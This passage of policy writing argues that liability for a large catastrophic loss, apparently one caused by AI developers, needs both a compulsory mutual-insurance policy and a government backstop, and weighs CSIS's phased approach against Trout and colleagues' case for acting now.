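Only the government could pay most of a $60 billion loss, but a compulsory $2 billion policy from a strict mutual insurer would do more to prevent one. A legislature that wanted to prevent such a loss and compensate its victims would need the policy as well as a government backstop. Developers would be less careful with only a backstop, and $2 billion would leave most victims unpaid.

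Supporters of a government backstop disagree about when to act. CSIS would have Congress prepare one now but phase it in, because without loss data the government cannot tell how large it should be. Trout and colleagues think waiting is a mistake, since in 2001 insurers withdrew before the government had a plan, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress could meet both concerns by deciding now who certifies a catastrophe, which safeguards members must adopt and how developers share the cost, while setting a low initial limit and reviewing it as incident reports accumulate.
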